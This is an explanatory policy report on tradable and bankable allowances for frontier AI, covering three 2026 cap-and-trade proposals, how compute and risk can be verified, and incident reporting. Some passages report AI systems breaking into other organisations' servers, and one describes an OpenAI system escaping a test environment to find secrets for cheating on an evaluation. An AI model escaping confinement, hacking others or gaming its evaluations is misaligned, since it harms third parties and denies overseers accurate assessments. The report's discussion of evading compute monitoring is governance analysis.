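# Tradable and bankable allowances for frontier AI development when incidents are random

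## What is a tradable allowance that can be saved or borrowed?

A tradable allowance is a transferable right to use one unit of something that a regulator limits. The regulator decides how much to allow in a period, issues that many allowances, and lets holders buy and sell them. Governments have used the method mainly against air pollution. The United States set up the Acid Rain Program for sulfur dioxide from power plants under a 1990 law, and the European Union started its Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) for greenhouse gases in 2005. Economists usually write "permit" for what regulators call an "allowance".

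A regulator could also issue allowances for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which a handful of companies build. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes tradable permits for the computation behind these models. The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that chips carry out to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, and 1e26 FLOP is a one followed by 26 zeros. FLOP counts work done, while FLOP/s measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares FLOP to the distance a car has travelled.

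An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its authorized scope. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. That summer, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, quoted in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), asking for tools to pace development deliberately. On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both called for limits, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

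### The compliance year

The regulator first sets the cap, the total number of allowances for the period. Some American schemes lower the cap in phases, and some adjust it as conditions change, according to *How Do Emissions Trading Programs Work?*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The regulator then distributes the allowances to firms' accounts, either for free or by auction. For sulfur dioxide, the EPA calculates each plant's share with a formula that includes its past fuel use, and it also holds a yearly auction. The EPA's *Frequent Questions about Allowance Markets* adds that each allowance has a serial number and that anyone may hold one, including brokers, environmental groups and private citizens.

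During the year a firm can use an allowance, sell it or keep it, and the best choice depends on the market price. If an allowance costs 100, a firm that can avoid a unit of pollution for less than 100 is better off avoiding it and selling the allowance. A firm that would have to spend more than 100 is better off buying one.

Someone also has to measure each firm's emissions. In the EU ETS, a factory needs an approved monitoring plan before the period begins. After the year ends, an accredited verifier checks the factory's emissions report, which must reach the authorities by 31 March; the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS* sets out the calendar. American power plants have instruments that measure their emissions continuously. Where no such instrument exists, the regulator relies on firms' own reports and on audits, which check those reports against the facts. The regulator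 need not audit every firm, and the audit probability is the chance that it checks a given firm's report in a given period.

The last step is settlement, when each firm must have enough allowances to cover its use over the year. A power plant that emitted 5,000 tons of sulfur dioxide needs 5,000 allowances in its account, normally by 1 March of the following year. The EU deadline is 30 September. The gap between the end of the year and the deadline gives a firm time to buy any allowances it lacks once it knows what it has emitted. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *Emissions variability in tradable permit markets with imperfect enforcement and banking*, used the same sequence in a laboratory market, where subjects traded, set a target for cutting emissions, learned how far chance had moved them off it, traded again and then reported. A plant in the Acid Rain Program must also stay within the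 separate limits that protect public health under the same law, no matter how many allowances it holds.

A firm that breaks the rules faces a fine, the loss of future allowances or, in some schemes, prosecution. The EU charges €100, raised each year with inflation, for each tonne a firm fails to cover, and publishes the names of the firms it penalizes. In the Acid Rain Program, a plant with too few allowances gives up future allowances equal to the shortfall and also pays a penalty per ton.

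### Two developers and three freedoms

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each receive 10 allowances a year. Each allowance covers one unit of harm, so the total cap is 20 units a year, and the market price of an allowance is 100. An allowance could instead cover training compute or estimated risk, but using harm keeps the arithmetic simple. In the first year, A's systems cause 8 units of harm and B's cause 12. Together they meet the cap exactly, but under a separate yearly limit for each developer, B has broken the rule and A has gained nothing by staying below its limit.

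The most familiar remedy is trade between firms. If B buys A's 2 spare allowances for 200, both developers have enough to settle, and the year's harm stays at 20.

Saving, which economists call banking, means keeping an unused allowance for a later year. A may prefer to save its 2 spare allowances, perhaps because it plans a riskier project, and so begin the second year with 12. Borrowing means using a later year's allowance now. If B finds nobody to buy from, it can cover its excess with 2 of its second-year allowances and begin that year with 8. Harm in a single year can therefore exceed the yearly cap of 20, but the regulator still controls the total over several years.

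Trade between firms works well when shocks are independent, because a shock that hits a single developer tends to leave another with allowances to spare. Mrozek and Keeler (2004), in *Pooling of Uncertainty*, use a two-period model of random emissions to argue that tradable permits keep the total closer to the regulator's target for a similar reason, which is that trading gives a firm with unexpected emissions one more way to respond. A common shock hits every firm at once. Cason and Gangadharan give the weather and the business cycle as examples for polluters, and an AI counterpart might be a newly discovered attack that works on every developer's models. If A and B each cause 12 units in the same year, neither has allowances to sell. They need 4 allowances from another year, so only saving or borrowing can help them.

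The regulator can set an exchange rate over time, which is the number of later allowances that one saved allowance is worth. A rate above one rewards saving and discourages borrowing. In *The Dynamics of Pollution Permits*, a survey of the economics, Hasegawa and Salant (2015) describe a 1997 proposal by Kling and Rubin to tie this rate to the interest rate. At 5 percent interest, A's 2 saved allowances would become 2.1 a year later, and B would owe 2.1 for the 2 it had borrowed.

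Existing schemes have allowed saving much more freely than borrowing. The comparison below, which Hasegawa and Salant take from Holland and Moore, shows the rules as of 2015.

| Scheme | Settlement | Saving | Borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid Rain Program (US, sulfur dioxide) | Yearly | Unlimited | None |
| EU ETS (greenhouse gases) | Yearly | Allowed, except from the first phase into the second | No explicit provision, but possible in practice from the next year's allowances |
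| Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (nine US states) | Every three years | Unlimited | Only within the three years |
| California (greenhouse gases) | Every three years, with a 30 percent down payment each year | Unlimited | Only within the three years, after the down payment |
| Waxman–Markey bill (US, greenhouse gases; never became law) | Yearly | Unlimited | From the next year's allowances; from two to five years ahead with interest |

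The last column understates how much borrowing goes on. Hasegawa and Salant point out that no scheme makes firms hold enough allowances at every moment. A power plant in the Acid Rain Program can run short in June and make up the difference before the deadline, which amounts to borrowing within the year. A three-year settlement period lets firms do the same over three years.

Borrowing is also closer to breaking the rules than the two terms suggest. Under the Acid Rain Program's penalty, B would have to give up 2 future allowances to cover its shortage of 2, and pay a fine. Under a borrowing rule, B would give up the same 2 allowances, perhaps with interest, but it would have committed no offence and would pay no fine.

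Saving gives a firm a reason to under-report its harm even when it has enough allowances. Suppose A reports 6 units of harm in the first year, when the true figure is 8. It then carries forward 4 allowances instead of 2, and the extra two are worth 200 at the market price. Stranlund, Murphy and Spraggon (2011), in *An experimental analysis of compliance in dynamic emissions markets*, therefore set separate penalties for an allowance shortfall, which means holding too few allowances to cover actual use, and a false report, which means declaring less use than occurred. The regulator in their model keeps a registry, so it always knows exactly how many allowances a firm holds, but it learns the firm's true use only through an audit.

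### Care and luck

A developer chooses how much to spend on safeguards but not how much harm its systems then cause, just as a power plant cannot fix its emissions to the ton when demand may jump or a filter may fail. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, objects to picturing AI development as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that the people who build AI can change the size of the risk. Luck can still play a large role, because taking more care changes the odds of harm but does not determine how much occurs in a particular year.

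Luck can make a yearly limit a poor test of how careful a developer is. In a hypothetical example, developers A and B each hold allowances for 10 units of harm a year. A takes proper care and can expect 10 units in an average year, while B skimps and can expect 12. Luck then adds 3 units, subtracts 3 or changes nothing, with equal chances and independently for each developer. A's total is therefore 7, 10 or 13, and B's is 9, 12 or 15. A exceeds its allowances one year in three despite its care, and B stays below its limit just as often. In three of the nine equally likely combinations, A records more harm than B.

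A regulator that sees only the year's total can fine every shortfall. This gives both developers a reason to take care, since care makes shortfalls rarer and smaller, but it also penalizes developers who have nothing to correct. Even if B took as much care as A, at least one of the two would have a shortfall in five years out of nine, and imposing fines takes money and effort. If the regulator instead excuses shortfalls that look like bad luck, B will claim bad luck too.

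Trade between the developers removes part of the problem, because A's good year can cover B's bad one. But even when both are careful, their combined total still exceeds 20 units in three years out of nine. Innes (2003) argues in *Stochastic pollution, costly sanctions, and optimality of emission permit banking* that saving and borrowing can deal with such years. When total pollution is random, trade over time can give firms efficient incentives to reduce it without the costly enforcement that a regulator would otherwise need. The scheme still includes fines. As Hasegawa and Salant summarize it, the result depends on the regulator correctly setting the exchange rate over time, the number of allowances and the schedule of fines for violations.

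## Who has proposed allowances for AI development, and on what terms?

Three proposals from 2026 would apply allowances to AI, but none models random harm together with saving and borrowing. Joel Christoph, writing for the World Economic Forum in February, proposed limiting the compute used in high-stakes training runs. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) would limit the electricity that companies use to run finished models. *AI 2040*, a long scenario published in July by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, would limit how many AI chips and robots countries build.

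Weisbach (2023) points out in *Regulatory Trading* that regulators rarely use trading outside environmental and natural-resource law. The exceptions include taxi licences, liquor licences and airport landing slots. Others have proposed trading in further fields, but governments have adopted few of those proposals, if any.

### A cap on high-stakes training runs

Under Christoph's scheme, the regulator first decides which training runs count as high-stakes, using compute thresholds and other signs of what a model can do. It then caps the total compute for those runs over a period and auctions allowances, which developers may trade. Christoph chose compute because it is easy to count. Cloud providers already log chip use by the hour, whereas assessing a model's abilities requires judgment.

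A risk weight, or multiplier, raises or lowers the number of allowances a run needs. Independent evaluators assess the developer's safeguards and the chance of misuse, and the regulator uses their findings to set the multiplier. A run that takes 100 units of compute needs 80 allowances with a multiplier of 0.8 and 150 with a multiplier of 1.5. If an allowance costs $1 million, safeguards that lower the multiplier from 1.5 to 0.8 save the developer $70 million. The scheme works only if evaluators can measure danger well enough for the regulator to set the multiplier, which is hard.

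Risk weights also loosen the cap on compute. If the regulator issues 1,000 allowances and every developer has a multiplier of 1, total compute cannot exceed 1,000 units. If every developer then earns a multiplier of 0.5, the same allowances cover 2,000 units. This is reasonable if the multipliers track danger, but if developers merely learn to score well in evaluations, total compute doubles with no gain in safety.

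For enforcement, Christoph relies on random audits and escalating penalties, which need only make compliance cheaper than evasion. If evasion saves a developer 100 and the regulator audits one run in ten, the penalty must exceed 1,000 for honest reporting to be cheaper. Christoph gives no figures for the audit probability, the penalties, the cap or the period's length, and doesn't mention saving or borrowing allowances. The auction revenue would help pay for auditors and evaluation facilities in countries that lack them.

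Christoph himself raises the main objections. He notes that compute is not the same as harm, that a developer might split a large run into pieces that each stay below the threshold, and that a government might use the monitoring system to spy on private research. He replies that financial regulators already act despite similar problems. They make banks hold more capital against riskier assets, even though risk is hard to measure and banks have reason to understate it.

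He also points to the EU ETS, where emissions have fallen by roughly 47 percent even though the early market had too many allowances and the price crashed. The fall is weaker evidence than it looks because other causes, such as cheaper renewable power, contributed to it.

### A cap on the electricity for running models

Bornstein and Bedi are mainly concerned with energy use and the dominance of large companies. They want to reward companies that do more with less computation, which would cut emissions and give universities and small firms a better chance to compete. Their cap covers inference, or running a trained model to answer users' requests. They estimate that OpenAI uses around 1e27 FLOP a year to answer 2.5 billion prompts a day, about as much as it takes to train a leading model.

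Bornstein and Bedi leave training out of their cap because they think capping all compute would be unrealistic and would damage research. A developer could therefore train a dangerous model without holding any allowances, so any gain in safety would be indirect. They worry that a few dominant companies will be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, and that nobody will be able to restrain those companies.

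Each allowance covers an amount of electric power, such as one megawatt. Companies receive their allowances free, since Bornstein and Bedi fear that a charge would drive them abroad. The formula for each company is:

*allowances* = *O* × *B* × *C*

*O* is the company's usual volume of inference, in FLOP. *B* is a benchmark for how much power a unit of computation should need. *C* is an assistance factor, normally 1, which the regulator can raise to reward clean energy or lower to punish monopolistic conduct or a violation in the previous year.

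Suppose two companies each perform 100 units of computation, the benchmark is 0.9 allowances per unit and *C* is 1. Each company receives 90 allowances. One has efficient hardware that needs 0.8 allowances per unit, so it uses 80 and has 10 left to sell. The other needs 1 per unit, so it uses 100 and must buy 10. The scheme also allows the efficient company to save its 10 for a later year. Bornstein and Bedi do not mention borrowing.

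However, the formula does not fix the total number of allowances. A company that doubles its inference will receive twice as many allowances once the regulator updates *O*. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as hardware improves and conclude that total computation will fall too. But the supply of allowances shrinks only if the benchmark falls faster than inference grows, and better hardware lets companies do more computation with each allowance.

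#### Why a company would compute less

Bornstein and Bedi support their proposal with a model of one company in one year. The company performs *x* units of computation. More computation makes its AI better, but with diminishing returns, so they write the remaining error as 1/*x*^*k*, where *k* is a positive number. Each unit also costs *a* in electricity, cooling and other expenses. The company chooses *x* to make the sum of error and cost as small as possible, and the best choice is:

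*x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1))

Under the scheme, the company has enough allowances for *F* units of computation and can buy or sell at a price of *b* per unit. Every unit it performs now uses up an allowance that it could have sold for *b*. The true cost of a unit therefore rises from *a* to *a* + *b*, and the best choice becomes:

*x* = (*k*/(*a*+*b*))^(1/(*k*+1))

The company computes less because *a* + *b* is larger than *a*. The free allowances make it richer but don't change how much it computes, because *F* does not appear in the answer.

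For example, suppose *k* is 1 and *a* and *b* are both 0.01. The company performs 10 units without the scheme and about 7.1 with it, a drop of 29 percent. If it received allowances for 10 units, it would sell the other 2.9 and be better off than without the scheme. Bornstein and Bedi likewise find that a company can gain if its allocation is large enough.

The model's weak point is that it takes the price of allowances as given. If every company resembled this one and had allowances for 10 units, they would all want to sell, with no buyers. The price would fall to zero, and each company would go back to 10 units. Allowances have a price only when they are scarce, and the model does not show that they would be.

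It also treats *F* as fixed, although the formula ties it to the company's own volume of inference. A company might therefore run more inference this year to receive more allowances later. The model covers only one year, so it cannot capture this, and Bornstein and Bedi leave out saving for the same reason. The model also does not include randomness.

They discuss two objections to their proposal. The first is that regulation may slow growth and innovation. They cite an estimate that regulatory restrictions reduced economic growth by around 0.8 percent a year between 1980 and 2012. The second is that national security may suffer if AGI requires enormous amounts of compute, because a country that restrains its companies could fall behind.

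Their best evidence against both is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that worked under American limits on chip exports. By their account, it matched leading models at a fraction of the cost. But this is a single case, and the export rules restricted access to chips outright, so it is weak evidence of how companies would respond to the mild price incentive that Bornstein and Bedi have in mind.

### A cap on chips and robots

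In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project calls the scenario "Plan A" because it recommends this course, though it does not claim to predict it. The participating countries confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, monitor the zones closely and cap the production of robots and compute. Governments auction allowances, which companies can then trade freely.

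Under Plan A, a company needs an allowance before it builds a robot or adds computing capacity, but it needs no further allowances to keep the hardware running. The cap therefore limits how much hardware exists, while other parts of the plan control how companies use it.

The scenario lets production of robots and compute grow fourfold each year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and computing capacity equal to 5 billion Nvidia H100 AI chips. Companies want far more, and an allowance for one robot costs about $200,000.

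Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing a podcast interview with the scenario's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, give a limit of one doubling a year, whereas the scenario's limit is fourfold growth, or two doublings. For robots and compute, the scenario's figure should take precedence. Rodriguez and Cox probably confused the cap on machines with the growth rate of the whole economy, which they put at about 85 percent in 2032–33, close to one doubling.

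At $200,000 each, allowances for all 80 million robots would bring in $16 trillion. The American government would pay out most of its allowance revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". According to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, the dividend would start at $45,000 per adult in 2032 and reach $1 million by 2035. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, treat the arrangement as a tax on capital combined with a basic income. They think it would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax, because companies have to pay before they build. A small group would still own the machines. Growiec and colleagues describe auctions and free trading of allowances, but no rule for saving or borrowing them.

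Each country would regulate its own companies, and the other countries would check that it did. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 percent of the relevant compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare to one another. The equipment for checking them would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data centre. As a last resort, the United States and China could destroy each other's compute. If the deal collapses, Kokotajlo wants the data centres built after it was made to be destroyed, because the extra chips would otherwise make a renewed race faster.

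#### Objections to Plan A

Many critics doubt that governments would agree to Plan A. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the scenario assumes the political change the policy depends on. He notes that individual authors give Plan A only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. Rodriguez and Cox report 5 to 20 percent for Plan A or something like it. Plan A's authors answer that a plan can be worth recommending even if governments will probably ignore it.

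Friedman also cites the authors' estimate of a roughly 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. This risk would be a particular problem for saving and borrowing, because if the scheme ended, saved allowances would become worthless and borrowed ones would never have to be repaid. Companies that expected a collapse would save too little and borrow as much as they could.

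Others find the rules incomplete. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, accepts that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see each other's compute and threaten to destroy it, but finds a gap in the procedures that would bind governments when they permit or forbid a particular use. A comment in the essay's LessWrong discussion compares the plan with nuclear deterrence. Both sides can detect a missile launch, but experts would argue over whether an AI developer had broken the agreement, and a threat deters less when nobody can be sure what triggers it. Inspectors can count chips, so this worry applies less to the cap on machines than to limits on research.

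Scott Alexander, who worked on Plan A, wrote Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* in reply to critics who fear that controlling chips would require governments to watch ordinary computer owners. He says consumer chips would become a concern only if their production seemed likely to roughly double from its current level. Governments could then extend the allowances to those chips, have manufacturers redesign them so they cannot train AI, or do both.

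A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why the US government would not simply take over the AI companies. If it did, an allowance market would serve no purpose, since trade requires several companies with separate owners and different costs.

People also disagree about whether AI is dangerous enough to justify such a plan. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, says the loudest objection is that superintelligence is not coming soon, so the plan would impose heavy burdens for no benefit. He accepts that people who believe this should oppose the plan. By contrast, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts the plan because he expects people to reach wrong answers about how to make superintelligence safe, even with AI's help. He sees more hope in a complete shutdown.

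### The terms side by side

| | Christoph | Bornstein and Bedi | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Safer training of frontier models | Lower energy use and more competition | Slower AI progress, with the gains widely shared |
| Unit | Compute in high-stakes training runs, adjusted for risk | Electric power for inference | A robot or an amount of computing capacity |
| Who sets the cap | A regulator | A governing body, through its benchmark | The participating countries, by agreement |
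| Allocation | Auction | Free, by formula | Sale to the highest bidder |
| Saving | Not mentioned | Allowed, but not modelled | No rule reported |
| Borrowing | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No rule reported |
| Enforcement | Random audits and escalating penalties | Harsh penalties, and possibly fewer allowances after a violation | Monitored zones, checks by other countries and the threat of destroying compute |

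In all three schemes, companies largely choose the quantity that the cap limits. A developer decides how long to train a model and how many chips to install, so it can usually stay within its allowances by planning ahead. Inference is a partial exception, because a sudden rise in demand could leave a company short of allowances. Saved allowances would help cover the shortfall.

None of the schemes makes a developer give up allowances when its systems cause harm, which depends far more on luck than do the activities that require allowances. At most, an incident might lead Christoph's evaluators to raise the developer's multiplier for later runs. Innes's argument about saving and borrowing would apply more directly if each allowance covered a unit of recorded harm.

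## What should an allowance count, and can it be verified?

Recorded harm would suit Innes's argument best, but it is much harder to count than training compute. A compromise is to count estimated risk, which is training compute multiplied by a risk weight.

A regulator would want a unit that tracks harm closely, that auditors can measure, that developers can't easily game, and that rewards every useful precaution. Each candidate unit falls short on at least one of these criteria.

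| | Training compute | Estimated risk | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to harm | Loose | Closer, if the weights are right | Direct, but only for harm that has happened and come to light |
| Measurement | Good with cooperative developers and cloud providers | Good for the compute, poor for the weight | Depends on detection and honest reports |
| Ways to game it | Splitting runs, moving computation to after training, using unregistered chips | The same, plus scoring well in evaluations without becoming safer | Hiding incidents, or not looking for them |
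| Precautions it rewards | Training less | Training less, and safeguards that evaluators recognize | Anything that prevents recorded harm |

### Training compute

A model's average error falls smoothly as training compute grows, but its practical abilities can appear suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early versions could hardly do arithmetic until performance jumped at around 2e22 FLOP. Some researchers think all-or-nothing scoring explains such jumps, although many tasks do depend on getting the right answer. A small increase in compute, and therefore in allowances, can come with a large increase in what a model can do.

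Compute also doesn't measure what happens to a model after training. Two identical training runs need the same number of allowances, even if one developer sells its model to millions of people with few safeguards and the other keeps its model in the laboratory. For reasons like these, the article recommends using compute as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. In Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), its 2025 law on frontier AI, California's legislature warns that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too (text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025).

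There is also no agreed way to count training compute. Most estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The EU's AI Act also includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, and the compute used to generate artificial training data. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for pre-training, 40 for artificial data and 10 for fine-tuning. It would need 100 allowances under the usual convention and 150 under the EU's. The narrower definition would also encourage the developer to shift work from pre-training to the stages that need no allowances.

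A threshold also gives developers a reason to split runs, which worries Christoph. If runs below 1e26 FLOP need no allowances, a developer can split a run of 3e26 FLOP into four equal pieces and need none. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a calculation that a developer could have disguised the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8e23 FLOP, as 58 separate jobs of 1e22 FLOP. Splitting doesn't reduce the number of allowances needed if the regulator adds up all of a developer's computation over the year. But a developer can rent chips from several cloud providers, and none of them will see the total unless they share information.

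Developers can also improve a model after the computation that counts toward its allowances. According to Ansari, fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pre-training, so regulators would struggle to track it. Developers can also use distillation, in which a large "teacher" model helps to train a smaller "student". A developer could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell a capable student that falls below the threshold. Requiring allowances for the teacher closes most of this gap, but the developer can still produce many students from it at little extra cost. A model can also perform better by using more compute to answer each request. For a widely used model, the total compute used to answer requests can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude.

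The main weakness of counting plain compute is that the only precaution it rewards is training less. A developer that spends $50 million on better security still needs the same number of allowances. If the definition covers all computation before release, the developer needs extra allowances for safety training.

### What a regulator can check today

When Ansari reviewed the rules in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom in April 2026, all three relied on developers' own figures for training compute. None had an independent technical way to check them. (The American reporting rules had already lapsed, because President Trump revoked the order behind them in January 2025.)

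Ansari rates 20 hardware-related ways to monitor, verify or control AI compute. The scale runs from "currently deployable" through "near-term", which means that engineers still have work to do but need no new science, and "requires R&D", for ideas that lack working prototypes, to "speculative". The ratings are one author's reading of published work, and no panel of experts has checked them. The most relevant for an allowance scheme are these:

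| Method | What it can establish | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | How many chips a customer used, of what type and for how long | Deployable now | Misses companies' own data centres |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether a group of chips is training AI | Deployable with cooperative providers, near-term against evasion | No systematic tests against disguised workloads |
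| Power monitoring | Whether a site is running a very large computing job | Deployable now, for coarse detection | Cannot tell AI training from, say, climate simulation |
| Inspection of data centres | What equipment is on site | Deployable now | Takes a lot of labour and is not continuous |
| Chip registry | Who holds each advanced chip | Near-term | Does not show what the chip computed |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term in software | Tamper-resistant versions still require R&D |
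| Metering on the chip | How many operations the chip performed | Requires R&D | No working prototypes |
| Licences enforced by the chip | Whether the chip may go on running at full speed | Requires R&D | An owner with physical access may defeat it |

A registry looks manageable because so few factories make advanced chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants could make chips below 14 nanometres, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that a single company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. The regulator could record new chips as they leave the factory. Chips already in use are harder to register because their owners would have to declare them. Customs data, inspections, electricity use and infrared images can help find undeclared data centres, but a small group of smuggled chips could easily escape notice.

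Even a perfect registry only sets an upper limit on how much a developer has computed. A developer with 10,000 registered chips, each capable of 1e15 FLOP per second, can perform at most 8.64e25 FLOP in 100 days. If it reports 3e25, the regulator can't tell from the registry whether it has left anything out. Cloud records narrow the range considerably when the developer rents its chips. When it owns them, the regulator has to combine power records with inspections and the developer's own logs.

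Software can help choose which jobs to audit. In one set of tests that Ansari cites, a classifier recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, using signals such as power draw and network traffic. But those tests were run under cooperative conditions, and a developer trying to save allowances would have a reason to disguise its work.

Metering on the chip would be more direct. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their own operations, but engineers built the counters for debugging, and anyone with access to the firmware can reach them. One proposed design is close to a built-in allowance, with thousands of tiny security circuits on each chip holding a balance that falls with every authorized computation. The chip would stop working properly when the balance reached zero. A milder proposal would slow a chip to 1 percent of its normal performance once its licence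 expired. Neither exists as a governance tool. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and another four years before enough chips contain it.

Experts disagree about whether such hardware could ever satisfy rival governments. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". A domestic scheme has an easier task because it only has to make cheating more expensive than buying allowances, not defeat a foreign intelligence service. The Board also describes a system that needs no new chips. A developer would notify the authorities before a large training run, and the cloud provider would confirm the notification before granting access. At the same step, the provider could check the developer's balance in an allowance registry.

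These checks all work best when training happens in a few large data centres. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on chips spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. Ansari considers it unclear whether this method can keep up with the frontier. If it can, counting compute will become much harder.

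For now, a national regulator could probably keep reasonable accounts of the compute that large developers rent or declare, but it couldn't assure other governments that nobody was training in secret.

### Estimated risk

With Christoph's risk weights, allowances would reward developers for safeguards as well as for smaller training runs. Adding the weights makes compute no harder to check, but the weights themselves depend on evaluators' judgment.

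The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even developers struggle to directly verify many properties of their own models, and that tools for examining a model's inner workings are not yet reliable enough to convince outsiders. It is more hopeful about checking whether a developer has followed an agreed testing procedure. Auditors may therefore be able to confirm that a test took place without knowing whether its result is a good measure of danger.

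Models can also distort their own evaluation results. In July 2026, an OpenAI system broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), OpenAI said its system was looking for secret information that would help it cheat in an evaluation. If a model's score determined how many allowances its developer needed, this kind of cheating would save the developer money, even if no one there intended it.

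#### What a wrong weight does

A weight of 0.5 lets 1,000 allowances cover 2,000 units of compute. If every unit really carries one unit of risk, so that the correct weight is 1, the official accounts show 1,000 units of risk but the true figure is 2,000. In general:

*true risk* = *allowances* × (*correct weight* / *assigned weight*)

Trade can make such errors worse. Suppose developers A and B each hold 500 allowances and both should have a weight of 1, but evaluators give A a weight of 0.5. Without trade, A uses 1,000 units of compute and B uses 500, so the true risk is 1,500. Each allowance covers two units of compute for A but only one for B. If extra compute is equally valuable to both, A can outbid B for every allowance, raising the true risk to 2,000. A would probably stop buying before then because extra compute brings diminishing returns, but trade would still move allowances towards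 the developers whose danger evaluators have most underestimated. Overestimates elsewhere do not cancel this out, because a developer whose weight is too high has a reason to sell.

#### The comparison with banks

Bank regulation has used risk weights for decades. Under the first Basel accord, a 1988 agreement among bank supervisors, a bank needed capital equal to at least 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets. Company loans normally had a weight of 100 percent and home mortgages 50 percent, so a bank needed $8 million of capital for $100 million of company loans but only $4 million for the same amount of mortgages. If the mortgages were as risky as the company loans, the bank had half the protection it should have had against losses on them.

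Supervisors later let large banks estimate risk with their own models, and banks with similar assets sometimes got very different estimates. In 2017 the supervisors agreed that a bank's own models may not bring its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of the figure under the standard rules.

An AI regulator could copy the floor. If the standard weight is 1 and no developer's weight can go below 0.725, the mistake in the example above raises true risk to about 1,380 units instead of 2,000. But developers whose safeguards really are excellent would get less credit for them.

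Bank capital rules are only a partly encouraging precedent. Some borrowers default every year, so supervisors can compare the risk weights with actual losses. Serious AI incidents are too rare, and models change too quickly, for a similar check. The bank rules also limit each bank's risk separately. A bank can't buy another bank's spare capital ratio, so an error in one bank's weights doesn't draw in risk from the rest of the system, as it does in the trading example.

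### Recorded incidents

If allowances count incidents, the regulator doesn't have to predict harm. Counting incidents also rewards any precaution that works, including one that no evaluator thought to test, such as releasing a model more slowly. But the regulator has to find out about incidents, and under current reporting laws it learns of only some of them.

#### What developers must report

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. The model's developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

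California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, according to the statute's text on CounselStack. The law mainly addresses catastrophic risk, which a State Assembly analysis describes as risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

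The attack on Hugging Face showed how much this approach can miss. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law by requiring monitoring during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

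New York and Illinois have followed California with similar frameworks, as Ziosi (2026) describes in *Trust but Verify*. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law was the first in the country to require third-party safety auditors, who could help check a developer's record of incidents.

Californians cannot obtain companies' incident reports through public-records requests (CalMatters, 2025). The state shares the reports with legislators and the governor, but even those copies may omit material that a company calls a trade secret. The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first annual report on critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Keeping incident reports confidential would be a problem for an allowance market. Developers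 deciding whether to buy, sell or save allowances need some idea of how scarce they will be, which depends on how much harm other developers have recorded.

#### From a report to an allowance

Today's laws require a developer to describe what went wrong. An allowance scheme would also have to assign each incident a number. For example, a break-in at another company might use up 5 allowances and a death 100. The regulator would still have to set these risk weights, but it could do so after seeing what happened, which is easier than judging a model in advance.

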